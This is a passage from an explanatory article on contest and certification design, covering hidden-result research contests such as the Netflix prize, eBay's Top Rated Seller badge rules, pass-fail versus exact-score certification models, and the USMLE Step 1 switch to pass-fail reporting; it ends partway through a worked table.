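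The gains it reports are far larger than 4/3. Compared with an open contest, the best effort improves by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, and total effort by a factor proportional to n. These gains cannot keep growing with n in equilibrium if ability has an upper limit. A finalist can always make no effort and lose nothing, so the finalists' combined cost of effort will not exceed the prize budget on average. If the highest ability is 1 and the budget is 1,000, average total effort cannot exceed 1,000, however many people register.

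*When Everyone Can Submit* notes that an equilibrium is often not guaranteed to exist in earlier shortlist models, including this one. Its own model always has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, so the smaller gain it finds is more credible.

### When contestants search for a good result

Effort often means trying again, such as testing another design or algorithm. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies N equally able contestants who pay a cost c for each attempt. The quality of each attempt is random, and contestants decide after each one whether to stop. The best submission wins a prize W.

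If there is no limit on attempts, each contestant holds out for a result in the top share p of all possible results. A result exactly at this standard is worthless, because every rival will submit something better. A result above it is equally likely to finish in any position, so it wins with probability 1/N. Another attempt is just worth its cost when pW/N = c, which gives

$$p = \frac{Nc}{W}$$

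With a prize of 1,000 and a cost of 10 per attempt, two contestants each keep trying until they get a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average. Ten contestants each stop at a result in the top 10 percent, which takes 10 attempts on average. Either way, they make about 100 attempts in total and spend as much as the prize is worth. The winning result is slightly better with two contestants, averaging in the top 0.67 percent versus the top 0.91 percent with ten.

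A deadline can reverse the effect of extra rivals. If contestants have only a few attempts, one may win with a mediocre result because all the others have run out of attempts without finding anything good. An extra rival makes such a win less likely, which is a reason to reject a mediocre result and try again. But contestants also have a reason to stop, because the rival makes even a good result less likely to win. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same prize and cost, and assumes that contestants can go back to an earlier result.

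| Number of contestants | Standard for stopping, unlimited attempts | Standard for stopping, two attempts at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | top 2 percent | top 10 percent |
| 5 | top 5 percent | top 6 percent |
| 10 | top 10 percent | top 4 percent |
| 20 | top 20 percent | top 3 percent |
| 50 | top 50 percent | top 5 percent |

When contestants can make at most two attempts, they become more selective about which result to accept as the field grows to 20, but less selective by the time it reaches 50. If each attempt costs 200 instead of 10, they become less selective as soon as the field grows beyond two. They then stop at any result in the top 52 percent in a field of two, the top 53 percent in a field of three and the top 75 percent in a field of four.

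This corrects Taylor's earlier claim that, in the version with a deadline, the standard always falls as contestants join. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that Taylor's derivation left out the effect of rivals on lucky wins. Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently found the same error in 2026.

TopCoder's 75-minute limit is a deadline of this kind, yet average scores were lower in rooms with more competitors. The model may fit those contests poorly, because programmers differed widely in skill and could choose how hard to concentrate.

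Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that a planner who values the quality of the winning result should admit two contestants if attempts are unlimited. A larger field can be better if a deadline limits attempts and the best results are far better than typical ones. They compare this to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that backed several COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel.

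## A research contest decided by a yes-or-no breakthrough

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that made its film recommendations 10 percent more accurate. An entry either met that target or failed, and nobody knew at the start whether the target was reachable. According to Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014), a multinational team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the prize in 2009.

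The target was a fixed pass mark, like the one in an exam. Unlike exam candidates, though, entrants in a research contest don't know in advance that passing is possible, and have to judge this from their own failures and those of their rivals. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study how an organiser who needs only one success should run such a contest. They show that keeping results secret until a deadline and splitting the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then can work better than the more obvious design, an open race in which the organiser announces any success at once and gives the whole prize to the first entrant to succeed.

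### When entrants give up

In the model, the problem is either solvable or impossible. Everyone starts with the same prior probability, p₀, that it is solvable. If it is, an entrant succeeds at a constant rate λ while working. With λ = 0.1 per week, for example, a success takes ten weeks of work on average. Work costs c per week, and the prize is V.

The longer entrants work without success, the more likely it is that the problem is impossible. After A weeks of failed work, counting everyone's weeks together, the probability that it is solvable is

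$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{-\lambda A}}{p_0\,e^{-\lambda A} + 1 - p_0}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not effort. The term e to the power −λA is the chance that A weeks of work would fail on a solvable problem.

In an open race, a week's work is worth pλV, so entrants give up when p falls to c/(λV). Suppose p starts at 50 percent, the prize is 1,000, λ is 0.1 and work costs 20 a week. Entrants then give up when p falls to 20 percent, after about 14 weeks of combined work. The organiser has a 37.5 percent chance of getting a success before then.

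More entrants would not improve the chance of a breakthrough, because each would give up sooner. In an open race, everyone can infer from the lack of an announcement that all the others have failed too. With two entrants, each gives up after about seven weeks, and with ten, each gives up after about ten days.

### Two entrants with two attempts each

The organiser has to decide how to divide the prize among those who succeed, and when to reveal successes. Unlike in the Baja California hackathon, the number of winners is not fixed in advance.

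Halac and colleagues use an example to show how the two decisions interact. Two entrants can each make up to two attempts. Scaling the paper's numbers up to a prize of 1,000, each attempt costs 100. There is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. A first attempt is worth 187.5, more than it costs, so both entrants make one. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to an entrant whose first attempt failed.

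| Contest | If the rival succeeded | If the rival failed | If the entrant doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, first success takes all | 0 | 75 | – |
| Open, equal sharing | 250 | 75 | – |
| Hidden, first success takes all | 0 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Hidden, equal sharing | 250 | 75 | 104 |

When both entrants have failed, the chance that the problem is solvable drops to 20 percent. A second attempt then has a 10 percent chance of success, and a success would bring in 750 on average, since the rival might succeed in the same round. The attempt is therefore worth 75, less than it costs, so in an open race both entrants give up.

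Secrecy alone lowers the average value of trying again to 62.5, because there is a one in six chance that the rival has already succeeded and taken the whole prize.

Sharing the prize doesn't help on its own either. Two entrants who have both failed still learn of each other's failure and give up. An entrant whose rival has succeeded does try again, because the problem is now known to be solvable and half the prize is available, but by then the organiser already has the one success it needs.

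With both secrecy and sharing, a second attempt is worth 250 if the rival has succeeded and 75 otherwise. The average is 104, just above the cost of an attempt, so entrants who have failed try again, including when both have failed and the organiser needs another attempt. The chance of at least one success rises from 37.5 to 46.9 percent. One in six second attempts is wasted because the rival has already succeeded.

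### The condition for hiding results

In the version of the model where entrants work continuously, an entrant in a hidden contest learns only from their own failures. With two entrants and equal sharing, each gives up after T weeks, where

$$p\,\lambda V \times \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda T}}{2} = c$$

Here p depends only on the entrant's own T weeks of failure. The fraction is the share of the prize a successful entrant can expect. If the problem is solvable, the rival fails with probability e^(−λT), in which case the successful entrant gets the whole prize. If the rival also succeeds, they get half each.

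In the earlier example with a cost of 20 a week, each entrant now works for up to 9.2 weeks instead of 6.9, and the organiser's chance of a success rises from 37.5 to 42 percent.

With two entrants, a hidden contest with equal sharing beats an open race exactly when

$$\frac{\lambda V}{2} > c$$

This means that an entrant who knew that the rival had succeeded would still find it worthwhile to work for half the prize. This condition determines whether hiding the rival's result keeps an entrant working past the moment when both would give up in an open race. At that moment, if the rival has failed, one more hour of work is only just worth the effort. Hiding the result therefore keeps the entrant working only if that hour would be more than worth the effort when the rival has succeeded.

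Suppose the prior is 80 percent and work costs 60 a week. Working for half the prize is worth only 50 a week, so the open race is better. It gives the organiser a 50 percent chance of success, compared with 45 percent for the hidden contest.

The prior does not appear in the condition, but it matters because nobody starts work unless p₀λV is greater than c. If the problem has at most an even chance of being solvable, any prize large enough to get two entrants started is also large enough to make the hidden contest better than an open race.

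With more than two entrants, the best rule may be to hide only some of the successes. Halac and colleagues consider contests where an earlier success never earns less than a later one. They find that the organiser should split the prize equally and say nothing until k entrants have succeeded. Here k is the largest number, up to the size of the cohort, for which λV/k is at least c. If λV is 100 and work costs 30 a week, the organiser should announce the third success, and everyone else will then stop. When k is 1, the contest is an open race.

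Extra entrants can also help in a hidden contest. In one example with a prior of 95 percent, the chance of success is about 93 percent in an open race of any size, but nearly 95 percent in a hidden contest with three entrants, which is the best number. The gain is small, but the result differs from the shortlist models, where the advice is to admit two contestants.

### Keeping a success secret

This comparison leaves out a drawback of secrecy. An organiser who could use a breakthrough immediately has to wait for the deadline, whereas an open race ends with the first success.

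Entrants might also reveal their own successes to discourage rivals. Halac and colleagues show that this would backfire if λV/n is at least c, because rivals would learn that the problem is solvable and work harder. In the Netflix contest, only the company could tell whether an algorithm had reached the target, since it tested entries on private data. An entrant probably could not have proved a success to rivals without giving them the algorithm.

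Patent law raises a similar issue. Until 2013 the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something, but it now gives them to the first to file. Filing makes an invention public, so Halac and colleagues compare the new rule to an open race. Under the old rule, inventors had more reason to keep quiet, and those who disputed who came first often shared the rights. The model suggests the old rule could produce more inventions when nobody knows what is feasible, though they acknowledge the comparison is imperfect.

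### A test with poker chips

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-attempt version on 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Each attempt was a draw of a poker chip from a bag, and a green chip was a success. There was a 20 percent chance that every chip in the bag was black; otherwise, some were green. The prize was $40, and participants received $6 for each draw they chose not to make. They decided in advance whether to draw again after a failure in each of the four kinds of contest, with five different shares of green chips.

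The clearest result came when a solvable bag held 75 percent green chips, so a failed draw was strong evidence of a bad bag. If both players had failed in an open race, a second draw was worth $3.75, compared with about $8 in a hidden contest with equal sharing. Participants were 60 percentage points more likely to draw again in the hidden contest, as the theory predicted.

With 25 percent green chips, the theory predicted that people would draw again in the open race but not in the hidden contest. Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference between the two. This is weak evidence against the theory, because under the model a second draw was worth $6.06 in the open race and $5.86 in the hidden contest, and few people would notice that one was slightly above $6 and the other slightly below. At the other three shares of green chips, the theory predicted no difference, and they found no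 significant one.

The theory did worse on hidden contests where the first success took the whole prize. It predicted that nobody would draw again after failing. With 75 percent green chips, participants were about 43 percentage points more likely to draw again than in an open race where both had failed, though 16 points less likely than when they would share the prize. A second draw was worth $2.34, but someone who forgot that the rival might already have won would have valued it at $9.38. Secrecy may therefore encourage effort partly because people overlook the chance that a rival has already won.

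Experienced entrants might not make that mistake. The participants couldn't learn from their results because they made all their decisions before seeing any. They were also eager to draw in general. When only 5 percent of the chips in a solvable bag were green, a first draw was worth $1.56, but they chose to give up $6 for it about two-thirds of the time.

The experiment also confirmed that sharing an openly announced prize leads to wasted work. When 75 percent of the chips were green, participants were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again if their rival had succeeded than if both had failed.

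Announcing results can also reduce effort in contests judged on quality. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) show in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* that a public leaderboard can lead to fewer attempts and a worse winning result when a contest has a fixed deadline. Their laboratory results largely support this.

### Spending the whole prize on effort

Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, also recommend equal sharing, but for a different reason. In their model, everyone knows that success is possible, and the organiser wants the most total effort it can get for the prize. An organiser may value more than one success because each can bring new ideas. They note that Netflix never used the winning algorithm and instead used a combination of two that had performed less well, to save on engineering work.

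Suppose two entrants compete for a prize of 1,000, λ is 0.1 per week and work costs 60 a week. A success takes ten weeks of work on average and so costs 600. In an open race, the two entrants together do an average of ten weeks of work and receive 1,000, for an average joint profit of 400. The organiser could instead offer each entrant a separate reward of 600, but the 1,000 budget covers only one such reward, leaving 400 unspent.

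Entrants will not work if they expect to lose money, so a prize of 1,000 can pay for at most 16.7 weeks of work. To get that much work, the organiser must always pay out the whole prize, and a success must be worth 600 on average whenever it comes. If a success were worth more at some times than at others, entrants could save their effort for those times and make a profit.

Ely and colleagues show that equal sharing can meet both requirements if the organiser runs the contest in cycles, each lasting about 16 weeks in this example. The organiser privately tells entrants as soon as they succeed, but says nothing about their rivals until the cycle ends. If anyone has succeeded by then, the contest ends and the successful entrants split the prize equally. Otherwise, the organiser announces that nobody has succeeded and starts another cycle.

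A rival has an 80 percent chance of succeeding within a cycle. An entrant who succeeds therefore has an 80 percent chance of getting 500 and a 20 percent chance of getting 1,000, which averages 600. No prize money goes unspent, because the cycles continue until somebody succeeds.

News that nobody has succeeded encourages contestants here, because they have nobody to share the prize with yet. In the model of Halac and colleagues, the same news discourages them, because it suggests that the problem may be impossible.

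The two papers also consider prizes of different sizes. Ely and colleagues assume that the budget is too small to give every entrant a worthwhile reward for success, so λV/n is less than c. With two entrants, this is the case where Halac and colleagues recommend an open race. The recommendations differ because the organiser in Halac and colleagues' paper wants only one success, and Ely and colleagues agree that an open race is good enough for that.

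### A second chance after the first success

The contest with cycles takes nearly 17 weeks on average in this example. An organiser in a hurry could use a countdown instead. In the Netflix contest, the first entry to reach the target started a 30-day countdown, after which Netflix would declare a winner.

Ely and colleagues find that the fastest way to get the maximum effort is a "second chance" contest. It starts a countdown after a set number of successes and ends early if one more entrant succeeds. In the example, the first success gives the other entrant 11 more weeks. If the other entrant succeeds in that time, the second to succeed gets 600 and the first gets 400. Otherwise, the first gets the full 1,000. The contest lasts just under 12 weeks on average and still produces 16.7 weeks of work.

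The slower entrant can get more because nobody would keep working during the countdown for less than 600. The faster entrant has a one in three chance of keeping the whole prize, so their reward also averages 600. Neither therefore has a reason to delay reporting a success.

These schemes work only if entrants trust what the organiser tells them during the contest, and an organiser who wants them to work as long as possible has a reason to mislead them. If entrants would not believe any announcements, Ely and colleagues recommend setting a fixed deadline, giving no feedback, and splitting the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by the deadline. This produces less effort than the prize could motivate, partly because the prize goes unpaid if nobody succeeds in time.

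## A seller badge with a fixed pass mark

eBay gives a Top Rated Seller badge to every seller who meets certain standards, however many that is. Sellers want it because buyers see it on the search results page, before they see any ratings from past customers. Those ratings do little to separate good sellers from bad, since about 99 percent of them are positive. In 2016 eBay changed the standards, and Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, used the company's data on about 381,000 sellers to study how they responded.

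### What eBay changed

| | Before February 2016 | From February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a defect | Negative or neutral feedback, one or two stars for the item's description or shipping speed, buyer claims, cancellations by the seller | Claims that the seller failed to resolve and eBay decided for the buyer, cancellations by the seller |
| Maximum defect rate | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |
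| Late delivery | Counted as a defect if buyers complained | Separate limit of 5 percent, mostly from package tracking |
| Minimum sales in a year | $1,000 and 100 orders | $1,000 and 100 orders |

Under the old rules, a careful seller could lose the badge because of a slow courier or a harsh customer. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with sellers who never make a mistake but still get some complaints. By their method, if 1 percent of orders lead to a complaint, a seller with 100 orders has a 92 percent chance of staying within the old limit, and one with 2,000 orders is practically certain to. At a 3 percent complaint rate, the chance is 42 percent for the small seller and less than 1 percent for the large one. Sellers in categories with demanding customers therefore had to do better on everything else or give up on the badge.

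### Aiming for the mark

The new rules removed much of this noise. By the basic rule, less noise strengthens incentives near a pass mark and weakens them far from it. In the exam described at the start, halving the noise would double the value of an extra point of preparation for a candidate at the mark, but reduce that value to almost nothing for a candidate 20 points above the mark.

eBay announced the change five months ahead, so sellers had time to adjust. Hui and colleagues looked at sellers who already met the new limit on defects, and compared those who had delivered 5 to 6 percent of orders late, just missing the new limit, with those at 4 to 5 percent. After the announcement, the late rate of the sellers who had just missed fell by 0.46 percentage points relative to the others. It fell by another 0.31 points once the rules took effect. Defect rates, where both groups already qualified,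 showed no such difference.

Sellers with excellent records let them slip towards the limits. Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because sellers tend to return to normal after an unusually good or bad year. But that can't easily explain why the gap in late deliveries narrowed again when the rules came into force. Hui and colleagues had no comparison group of sellers outside the new rules, so their evidence on who changed most is stronger than their evidence on the overall change.

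A narrower test also gives sellers a reason to neglect whatever it leaves out. Hui and colleagues found no sign of this in the first six months. Buyers reported items that were missing or didn't match their description about as often as before.

### What buyers could learn from the badge

Before the change, the badge was harder to earn in categories with harsh customers than in those with lenient ones, though it looked the same in both. Afterwards, the share of sellers with a badge became more similar across categories. When Hui and colleagues compared sales of the same product in the same week, badged sellers' items sold for 1.5 percent more before the change and 1.8 percent more after it. Buyers apparently still considered the badge meaningful, even though it no longer reflected most of their complaints.

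In the published version of the paper, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) add that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in markets where eBay's records agreed more closely with customers' reports. In *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, Sifat and Alam (2026) interviewed the researchers, who advised platforms to assume that sellers will aim for whatever threshold the platform measures, to watch for declines in everything else, and to update the criteria when these appear.

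Sales also seem to have shifted towards larger sellers, at least in categories with harsh customers. A seller with many orders gains more from a badge that covers all of them. The researchers suggested certifying individual listings instead, so that a small seller could earn trust for one product without a long sales history.

### A bigger prize and a less informative pass

eBay could make sellers try harder by making the badge more valuable, for example with a larger discount on fees. An invented example illustrates what this can do to the informativeness of a pass. An entrant's result is ability plus effort plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. Strong entrants have an ability of 1 and weak ones 0, the pass mark is 2, and effort e costs e²/2.

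| Prize | Effort of strong and weak entrants | Share of strong and weak who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 and 0.14 | 41 and 3 percent | 13 |
| 4 | 1.45 and 0.59 | 67 and 8 percent | 8.4 |
| 8 | 1.98 and 2.63 | 84 and 73 percent | 1.1 |

A weak entrant needs two units of effort for an even chance of passing, which costs 2. When the prize is 2, that chance is worth only 1, so weak entrants hardly try. When the prize is 8, it is worth 4, and they work harder than the strong entrants, who are already likely to pass and have less to gain from more effort. Weak entrants' effort rises abruptly between these two prizes, and at a prize of 5, half of them pass.

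The ratio falls even as the prize rises from 2 to 4, although strong entrants add more effort than weak ones over that range. This is because strong entrants' pass rate rises by about 60 percent, while weak entrants' pass rate more than doubles from a very low base. With the same prize for everyone, the ratio never drops below 1 here, because strong entrants need less effort to reach any given result.

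Whether the lower ratio matters depends on what people want to learn from a pass. An employer hiring for ability loses most of the information, but a buyer who wants a parcel on time may not care whether the seller is naturally organised or had to work at it, as long as the effort continues.

The organiser can also raise the mark along with the prize. If the prize is 8 and the mark is 3, strong entrants face the same problem that weak ones faced at a mark of 2, so they put in 2.63 units of effort and 73 percent pass. Weak entrants put in almost no effort, and about one in 650 of them passes. The organiser gets more effort from strong entrants, and a pass becomes very informative.

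### What a percentile cut would fix

With a percentile cut, the mark rises automatically when everyone works harder. Suppose a very large cohort is half strong and half weak, the prize is 8, and the top half pass. The equilibrium mark is about 2.84. About two-fifths of the weak entrants work hard and the rest do almost nothing, so 75 percent of strong entrants and 25 percent of weak ones pass. The ratio of the strong pass rate to the weak one recovers from 1.1 to 3.

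But a percentile cut controls only how many entrants pass, and which ones pass still depends on who tries hardest. If a pass is worth 8 to weak entrants but only 2 to strong ones, the table implies that at a mark of 2, 73 percent of weak entrants pass and 41 percent of strong ones. That is 57 percent of the cohort, so a rule that passes the top 57 percent also sets the mark at 2 and produces the same result. Under either rule, a pass is then evidence that an entrant is weak. Something like this could happen if established sellers have loyal customers who would buy from them without a badge.

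### Prizes made of beliefs

So far the prize in this example has been a fixed amount. Much of the value of a real badge comes from what buyers infer from it, and that changes with who holds it. Suppose employers pay S more for someone they know to be strong than for someone they know to be weak. If they see only a pass or a fail, the prize for passing is

$$V = S \times \left[\Pr(\text{strong} \mid \text{pass}) - \Pr(\text{strong} \mid \text{fail})\right]$$

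With a mark of 2 and equal numbers of strong and weak entrants, S = 10 gives a prize of about 4.2. Doubling S to 20 raises the prize only to about 5, because more weak entrants now pass and employers trust a pass less. A prize of 8 would require an S of about 53. A prize that depends on employers' beliefs therefore partly limits how much less informative a pass becomes, while a cash prize does not.

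A pass that nearly everyone earns adds little to an entrant's reputation, but failing can still damage it. In the example with a prize of 8, a pass raises the chance that someone is strong from 50 percent to 53 percent, while a fail lowers it to 38 percent. People may then work hard mainly to avoid the stigma of failing.

In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site and found that eBay's seller badge raised demand more in categories where few other sellers had one. This is some evidence that even a fixed pass mark can make entrants rivals, because each new badge reduces how much the others raise demand.

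A stricter pass mark also changes what buyers believe about sellers who fail. Suppose three sellers have qualities of 9, 6 and 2. If the first two have badges, the average quality is 7.5 with a badge and 2 without. If a stricter rule takes the badge from the middle seller, the averages rise to 9 and 4. The worst seller gains from being grouped with the middle one. A research summary from the American Economic Association reports that more very low-quality sellers entered the market after eBay replaced its easier "Powerseller" badge with the Top Rated one in 2009. The gain from being grouped with better sellers may help explain this.

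### When pass-fail beats exact scores

Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, found that pass-fail certificates can be the best way to get producers to improve quality, even though publishing a precisely measured figure would give buyers more information and reward every improvement. Certificates that publish exact quality above a minimum standard can also be best.

In the simplest case, effort determines quality exactly. Sellers who pass then do only the minimum required, because buyers cannot see any quality above the mark. The choice of certificate therefore determines which levels of quality are worth producing. By making everything below the mark worthless, the certifier can push sellers to produce higher quality than they would if buyers saw exact quality.

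Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, works out when this is worthwhile. Buyers pay for the quality they infer, and producing quality q costs a person of ability θ q²/(2θ). With exact scores, each person produces a quality equal to their ability. To earn a pass, a person will produce up to twice that, where the cost equals the reward. With a pass mark, some people therefore do more, but others give up. The table applies Xiao's model to abilities between 0 and 1, with the best pass mark in each case.

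| Where abilities cluster | Average quality with exact scores | Average quality with pass-fail | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top (density 2θ) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 67 percent |
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 percent |
| Near the bottom (density 2 − 2θ) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 44 percent |

Pass-fail works best when the pass mark motivates more people than it discourages. When abilities cluster near the top, the best mark is 1.15, so to pass, even the most able person has to produce more than the 1 they would choose with exact scores. When abilities cluster in the middle, the best rule that doesn't use randomness reports exact quality above a minimum standard and only a fail below it. Xiao notes that these conditions for pass-fail, unlike Zapechelnyuk's, do not require people to be similar in ability.

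The comparison assumes that the certifier cares only about quality. The extra work is a burden on the people who do it, and those who barely pass gain nothing from it.

### Selecting people who can improve

A university or grant agency may want both to select the best candidates and to encourage them to improve. Augias and Perez-Richet (2023), in *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, show that a pass mark is also optimal here, under different assumptions. They assume that candidates value selection at a fixed amount, whatever outsiders infer from it, and that the effort needed to improve grows with the square of the improvement.

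Suppose a place is worth 8, an improvement of x points costs x²/2, and the pass mark is 10. Candidates who start between 6 and 10 improve to exactly 10, because even a four-point improvement costs no more than the place is worth. Those below 6 give up, and those above 10 have no reason to improve. A lottery with odds that rise with score would give the strongest candidates a reason to improve too, but it would turn away some who had improved and discourage weaker candidates who would have worked to reach a sure pass.

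Augias and Perez-Richet prove that these losses outweigh the gain if candidates become rarer as ability rises, at least in the range the organiser cares about. Xiao's result requires the opposite pattern, with more people towards the top. The two results are consistent because they compare a pass mark with different alternatives. Augias and Perez-Richet compare it with a lottery. Switching from a pass mark to a lottery mostly motivates people at the top, who are scarce in their model. Xiao compares a pass mark with exact scores. Using a pass mark instead discourages people below it, but there are few of them when abilities cluster near the top.

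The argument for a pass mark still holds when the number of places is limited, but the best mark is higher. It depends on candidates really improving. Earlier work by Perez-Richet and Skreta found that when candidates can only falsify their scores, the best selection rules involve randomness.

### Luck and the case for exact scores

The case for pass-fail is weaker when results depend partly on luck and the prize is what buyers believe about the seller. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) study a seller whose effort produces a noisy result, and mention eBay's badge as an application. If more effort makes better results consistently more likely, publishing exact results produces the most effort.

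For example, suppose buyers value a result for its own sake, and the result is effort plus luck drawn from a bell curve. If buyers see the exact result, one more unit of effort raises the seller's expected pay by 1. If they see only a pass or a fail, it raises expected pay by at most 0.64, however much luck varies. A small improvement rarely turns a fail into a pass, and the pay gap between the two is too small to make up for that, because buyers pay sellers in each group only for the group's average result.

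In Xiao's model, by contrast, people know exactly what they must do to pass, and a pass mark can force them to choose between a large effort and none. The sellers in Saeedi and Shourideh's model are also equally able, so the certifier cannot gain by giving up on weak sellers to push strong ones harder.

Their result changes if effort also affects how much outcomes vary. In research, for example, harder work can make both breakthroughs and complete failures more common. The certifier should then publish good results exactly and group the bad ones together, so that people who try something ambitious aren't fully penalized if it fails badly. If effort mainly prevents extreme results, as it does in maintenance, the certifier should group the best results together and publish the bad ones exactly.

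### When people can refuse the test

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* gives a reason for pass-fail certification that doesn't depend on effort. In their model, quality is fixed, the certifier wants to inform the public as accurately as possible, and firms decide whether to pay for certification. A mediocre firm may refuse to be certified if its exact score would be published, but agree if a pass would group it with better firms.

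Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and certification costs 0.4. With exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at 0.8 is indifferent because the public assumes that firms without a certificate average 0.4, so a certificate would raise its reputation by 0.4, exactly what it costs. With a pass mark of 0.5, a certificate raises a firm's reputation from 0.25 to 0.75. That gain is more than the certificate costs, so every firm above 0.5 applies.

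| What the certifier publishes | Firms that apply | Average squared error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail, with a mark of 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| A pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

The last row is what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an "honors" scheme, as when a school names its top students and gives everyone else the same diploma. They prove that the most informative scheme is always either this or pass-fail. Which of the two is more informative depends on the cost of certification and how quality varies. If there are many more low-quality firms than high-quality ones and certification is expensive, honors for the best firms would make an ordinary pass less attractive, so pass-fail is more informative. When certification is cheap enough, exact scores also work well, since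 few firms forgo it.

Product labels fit this explanation. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels from rich countries that Harbaugh and Rasmusen could classify, only 5 gave exact scores or more than a few grades, compared with all 5 mandatory labels. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. However, mandatory labels may differ in other ways, and there were only five of them.

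DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that pass-fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what to reveal. They add that a social planner could improve on this result by setting a higher standard.

### Finer grades and more competition

Grades can also depend on rank. In *Optimal grading contests*, Goel (2022) considers contests of this kind, where a grade is worth whatever employers infer from it about ability. Suppose there are four entrants, and employers would pay on average 80 for the ablest, 60 for the second, 40 for the third and 20 for the least able. If the teacher publishes the full ranking, these amounts are the prizes. If the teacher reports only that the top two passed and the others failed, employers pay the average for each group, so the prizes become 70, 70, 30 and 30.

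The total is 200 either way. Finer grades always move value from lower ranks to higher ones, so they make the contest more competitive. This doesn't always increase effort. Moving value from one middle rank to a higher middle rank makes moderately able entrants work harder, but the most able can relax because they have a better fallback if they miss first place. The least able also lose a prize they might have won.

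The best grading scheme therefore depends on how ability varies. If extra competition for the middle ranks raises average effort, the teacher should publish every rank, or at least every rank down to some cutoff. If it lowers average effort, the teacher should use at most three grades. When entrants cluster near the highest cost of effort, for instance, the best scheme has one grade for the top performer, one for the bottom performer and one for everyone else.

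In Goel's model, the top performer should always get a grade of their own, so a pass shared by several people is never the best way to maximise effort. This resembles Moldovanu and Sela's case for a single prize, but a teacher cannot put the whole budget into first place, because nobody will pay more for the top student than that student's ability is worth. Goel's result also depends on entrants not knowing one another's ability, and on the possibility that some of them find effort almost no burden.

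### Testing effort as well as results

eBay's new rules moved the test from results, such as customers' satisfaction, towards what sellers do, such as shipping on time. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, study this choice for a certifier who wants the highest total quality. A test of results lets talented producers "coast on their talent", because they can pass with little work.

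Suppose a talented firm gets two units of quality from each unit of work and an ordinary firm gets one. If the certificate requires a quality of 10, the talented firm does 5 units of work and the ordinary firm does 10, for a total quality of 20. If the certificate instead requires 7.5 units of work from each firm, they still do 15 units in total, but total quality rises to 22.5 because the talented firm does a larger share of the work.

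A test of work alone doesn't guarantee quality. If buyers suspect that only untalented firms will seek the certificate, they will pay little for it, and then no firm has a reason to earn it. A minimum standard for results prevents this by giving buyers a reason to trust every certificate.

Camboni and Carnehl find that the best pass-fail test for a cautious certifier gives firms two ways to pass. Firms can meet a high standard of quality, or meet a lower one and show that they did a required amount of work. Talented firms take the first route, and firms in the middle take the second. The lower standard guarantees that a pass is worth something. The higher standard is set low enough that the most talented firm would still try for it if buyers paid only for that guaranteed minimum. A certifier who was sure that buyers would trust the certificate could drop both quality standards and test only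 work.

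## A medical licensing exam that stopped reporting scores

Most doctors in the United States have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination, or USMLE, which has three steps. Medical students usually take Step 1, on the science behind medicine, before they start training with patients. Until January 2022, they received a three-digit score as well as a pass-or-fail result. Now, students who pass learn only that they passed.

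### Two contests in one exam

Step 1 exists to help state medical boards decide who may practise, so its designers made it most precise around the pass mark. But scores also mattered in the contest for places in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The National Resident Matching Program, which matches graduates to residency programmes, surveyed programme directors about two years before the change. NRMP (2020) found that the average programme had 6 places and received 789 applications. Ninety percent of programmes considered Step 1 scores when choosing whom to interview, a higher share than for any other factor. Students who were sure to pass could therefore still gain from a higher score.

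In 2019 the exam's sponsors invited teachers, students and regulators to a conference on scoring. The USMLE report on the conference describes concern about students' wellbeing and a "parallel curriculum" of exam preparation that competed with their courses. It also notes that the average applicant sent 90 residency applications in 2018, up from 78 in 2014, and that program directors had few ways besides scores to compare applicants from different schools. Participants broadly agreed that changing the exam would not fix these problems by itself.

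The sponsors announced in February 2020 that Step 1 would become pass-fail. According to USMLE's *Step 1 Pass/Fail Score Reporting Implementation Date*, the later steps kept their numerical scores. Students take one of these, Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), before they apply for residency.

### A smaller margin of safety

An invented example shows what the basic rule predicts. Suppose luck adds random variation to a student's score, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The pass mark is 196, and passing is worth 1,000. If the exam reports scores, each extra point is also worth 6 in the contest for residency. A strong student would expect to score 170 without studying, and a weaker one 150. Each further point takes 0.1 more effort than the one before.

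| Student | Expected score and chance of failing, scores reported | Expected score and chance of failing, pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 230, about 1 in 100,000 | 214, 1.4 percent |
| Weaker | 219, 0.2 percent | 212, 2.1 percent |

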